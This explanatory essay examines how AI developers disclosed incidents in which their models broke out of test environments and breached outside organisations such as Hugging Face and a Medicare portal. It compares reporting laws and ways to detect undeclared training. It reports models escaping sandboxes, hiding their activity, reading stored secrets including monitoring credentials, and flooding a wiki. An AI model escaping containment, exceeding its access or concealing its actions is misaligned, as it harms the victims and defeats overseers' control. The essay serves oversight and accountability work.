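The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates OpenAI's realisation about Hugging Face to 20 July. The Google dates are from The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces Anthropic's cases to April.

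The delays are the differences between the dates. Google's and Anthropic's are ranges because only the month or part of the month is available for some events.

| Case | Event to developer's knowledge | Developer's knowledge to public disclosure | Event to public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 43 days | 97 days |
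| Google | 7–13 weeks | 7–8 weeks | 16–20 weeks |
| Anthropic (earliest case) | 3–4 months | 9 days or less | 3–4 months |

For much of this time, the developers did not know what their models had done. OpenAI found the Medicare case by searching its old records after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic searched its own after OpenAI's announcement, according to *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). A developer that monitors its agents poorly can publish an incomplete report without hiding anything.

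The Hugging Face delay looks short because it is counted from the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment. The evaluation continued after another alert in June. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, an outsider might have asked about the test environment several weeks before the attack.

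In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell Australia and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short, provisional warning in August. When it did report the matter, it emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public and called it a "security vulnerability". Staff first read the email about 35 hours later. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September and the public five days later, so the government was responsible for the last two weeks of the public's wait.

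The email also contained an important error. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, and officials repeated this to their minister on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI stated that the model had retrieved credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI also listed three other Australian agencies whose systems its models had used. First notices will often contain mistakes, so anyone checking one should look for a later correction.

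Google told the three companies and the federal authorities about the event but chose not to disclose it publicly, saying that disclosure was not warranted because the model had stopped without doing damage. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bounties have agreed to let outsiders search their systems.

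### OpenAI's own deadlines

The framework that OpenAI published with its six reports sorts future ones into three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including some that affect outsiders, have no fixed deadline.

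OpenAI put the Hugging Face attack in the complex category, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI could therefore keep quiet longest about its most serious incidents without breaking its own rules. A fixed deadline for a two-line notice, with the full report to follow, would remove that problem.

The deadlines are still an improvement on earlier practice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates when OpenAI discovered several of the published cases. OpenAI had known about the cases it found on 25 May for 114 days before publishing them, about one from 9 July for 69 days, and about one from 9 August for 38 days. It has acknowledged that it often waited until it could group several findings or include them in the system card for a new model. An incident missing from a system card may therefore be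 one the developer is saving for its next publication.

### Which cases the reporting laws would have covered

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all require incident reports but define incidents differently. New York's reporting requirement starts in January 2027.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after a loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Essentially as in California | Serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
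| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

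The state laws would probably have missed most of the four cases, because nobody was hurt. The reporting trigger for deception might have covered the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and tried to hide what they were doing. Tests designed to provoke deception are exempt, but this one was meant to measure hacking ability. California would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could dispute that. The argument for coverage is weaker in the other cases, where the models mainly got past someone else's controls.

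The EU's trigger fits better because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is injured. However, the AI Act's duties apply to providers that place a model on the European market. The Next Web points out that the rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not released it. A publicly available model also took part, so the AI Office might have jurisdiction through that one.

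The model in the Medicare case was experimental and OpenAI never intended to release it, so the EU duty probably would not have applied. Anthropic's cases involved both released and internal models, so the duty might have applied to some and not others. Outsiders cannot work out whether Google owed the EU a report because it has not identified the version of Gemini involved in its cases.

If all three regimes had been in force and had covered both OpenAI cases, the deadlines for Hugging Face, counting from 20 July, would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, before all three. For Medicare, counting from 12 August, the deadlines would have been 15 August in New York, 17 August in the EU and 27 August in California. OpenAI emailed Australia two weeks after the last of these.

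A report filed on time might not have helped Australia, because none of these duties requires the developer to tell the victim. Data breach laws sometimes do, but usually when personal information is involved, and the Medicare portal held only aggregate statistics. An AI incident law should require the developer to notify both the regulator and someone at the affected organisation who has the authority to act.

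These deadlines also start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that never searches its records can leave incidents unreported without missing a deadline. Regulators could require developers to search their records regularly and to state which runs they searched and how many incidents they found. An auditor can test a claim such as "We searched every agent run from April to June and found no incidents."

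### Who else may know about an incident

Victims have their own logs and a reason to investigate. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked the company. At the time, no one there knew whose agents they were. The company had also gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But identifying the developer required information from OpenAI.

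Other victims don't notice an intrusion. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, learned about the June intrusion from OpenAI. Victims may also want to keep a breach quiet. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the June breach without mutual agreement. Such an agreement could give staff time to repair a system, but if it had no end date, the public would depend for information on two parties who might both be embarrassed.

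Testing contractors can spot a problem that affects several developers. The firm Irregular ran the tests behind Google's breaches and similar ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It told the developers about the breaches in late July, after the Hugging Face attack became public and some two months after Google's breaches occurred. On 18 September it confirmed that they were all part of the same issue. Each company alone might have treated its own case as an isolated accident. Irregular has limits as a source, because its clients pay it and the faulty tests were its own. It also left the developers to decide what to publish.

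Employees may know about an incident that left no trace outside the company. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

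Those conditions leave gaps. An engineer who knew about Google's breaches might have struggled to argue that three intrusions that did no damage revealed a catastrophic danger or broke SB 53. The section does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, and it does not cover most employees, because they do not work on critical safety risks. New York's act has no equivalent section. In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel.

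The dismissals at OpenAI in October also show why staff might hesitate to speak up, regardless of their legal protections. Someone who has resigned has less to lose, but may still fear a lawsuit or a reputation for disloyalty. Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident after a researcher resigned over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The order of events is not evidence that the resignation prompted the report.

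Journalists can ask a company specific questions it would rather not answer. Google confirmed its breaches only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Reporters usually need a tip first, and they can't compel anyone to hand over records, though parliaments sometimes can. A request by Australian senator Fatima Payman led to the release of the Medicare emails, which showed what OpenAI had first told the government and how officials handled it.

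Independent researchers can find undisclosed incidents from the traces AI agents leave on public websites. In September a group led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a dormant German site for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). This would not have worked on a private server, or if the site had deleted its edit history too.

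Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies had kept quiet. They favour licensed verification organisations, and Freedman leads Fathom, the non-profit behind California's bill on such organisations. They are right about official bodies, none of which was the first to find any of the four cases. But Hugging Face discovered the attack on itself, and the wiki researchers worked without a licence. A checker should search several of these sources for incidents, since each would have missed some of the cases.

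Even when outside investigators review an incident, the company can leave something out by setting the terms of the review. METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face attack covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that the review excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after those dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. Readers should therefore compare the dates an investigation covers with the dates of the incident.

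### Internal models and unpublished tests

A company can reveal an internal model without publishing a system card for it. OpenAI announced that one such model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. About two months later, according to thezvi, OpenAI reported that its standard pre-deployment tests had missed unwanted behaviour seen during limited internal use. Anyone who had noted the Erdős announcement already knew that OpenAI had a powerful model whose tests were not public.

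Checkers can build an inventory of a company's models from research announcements, incident reports and outside evaluators' publications. For each model, they should record whether the company has released it and where its safety results are. The inventory won't include models that nobody has mentioned, but it lets outsiders ask about a particular model, which is harder to dismiss than a general question about internal work.

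The best place to start looking for missing tests is the developer's own safety framework. If the developer promised four kinds of biology test there and the system card gives results for three, the fourth needs an explanation. Earlier cards and outside testers' publications may reveal other missing tests. An auditor could also check contractors' invoices. If a contractor billed for six rounds of cyber tests and the card describes four, the auditor can ask what happened in the other two.

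None of this would expose the hypothetical developer's run in which better tools raised the score from 12 to 26, because its own engineers did the work and the framework did not commit the developer to that run. Registering tests in advance, as with attested evaluations, would help if an outside body kept a dated copy of the register. The register should cover only tests that bear on a danger threshold, since engineers run many small experiments that don't need reporting. Computing logs could then show whether someone ran a large test without registering it.

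### Looking for undeclared training

Training a model at the scale the laws cover takes many chips running for a long time, so a secret run is hard to keep out of every record. A checker can compare the amount of computing a developer could have done with the amount it has accounted for.

Suppose the invented developer owns 100,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A period of 90 days contains about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips could perform:

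100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The developer reports using 1.2 × 10²⁶ for training and 0.9 × 10²⁶ to serve customers. That leaves 1.0 × 10²⁶, enough to train a model at the state laws' threshold.

The remainder could have an innocent explanation. Some chips break, others sit idle, and failed experiments use up time. The estimate of each chip's useful speed may also be wrong. If it is 10 per cent too high, nearly 0.3 × 10²⁶ of the remainder never existed. This kind of accounting can help find large undeclared runs, but a run a tenth the size of the threshold would be too small to distinguish from the error.

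It also covers only the chips the checker knows about. Suppose the manufacturer's records show sales of 130,000 chips to the developer, and an inspector counts 100,000. The other 30,000 may be broken, resold or in another building. If they are working together at the same speed, they could complete a run at the threshold in about 96 days.

Chip and cloud companies are valuable sources because they keep their own records. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, though not necessarily what the customer did with them. Resales and smuggling can make a chip manufacturer's records misleading. An AI developer may also have no outside supplier with a full record. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres.

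Besides counting chips, inspectors inside a data centre could examine network records, which can help to distinguish training from customer use because chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips answering separate customers' questions. The difference is less clear for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its training time generating answers. Inspectors could also ask for saved copies of a model from two points in a declared run, repeat the training between them, and check whether the result matches the later copy. This tests whether the developer described that run correctly, but inspectors would still need the chip count and the computing total to find a run missing from the list.

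### What works now and what needs building

A regulator with the necessary legal powers could already collect sales records and cloud bills, count chips at known sites, and interview staff. Satellite images and electricity use can point to a large undeclared data centre, although neither reveals what its chips are used for. A company could spread undeclared work over smaller sites or hide it among ordinary computing.

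More reliable methods need equipment that doesn't yet exist in a dependable form. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI work. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that most of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined attempts to cheat.

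Using several verification methods matters because each can fail. A government might tamper with a monitoring device or intimidate data centre staff, but it would have to do both well to hide a run from inspectors who used both the device and the staff's accounts. Between rival states, this added assurance justifies a large expense. A regulator checking a company in its own country can often manage with fewer checks, because it can demand documents and punish people who falsify them.

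Companies and their customers have good reasons to object to close monitoring. Detailed computing records could reveal which hospital or newspaper uses a model and when. Inspectors with access to a server might copy model weights or learn a trade secret. To reduce these risks, regulators could collect only the number of chips, the start and end times, and the total operations for large jobs, and require inspectors to read anything more detailed on site. Totals reveal less about customers than detailed records do, but they are easier to falsify.

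Monitoring equipment can become a target. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July included credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. A hostile state would be tempted to break in through a device installed in thousands of servers, and engineers can't protect the device merely by keeping its design secret. Inspectors and companies would both need to examine the design, and neither should be able to alter the device alone.

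Governments could also misuse a device that can report or stop an undeclared training run, by spying on lawful research or shutting down a critic's computers. Baker and colleagues accept that verification needs protections against abuse and the concentration of power. A sensible first step would be to compare sales records with physical counts at the few largest data centres, which would test the companies' declarations without giving anyone remote control over a chip.
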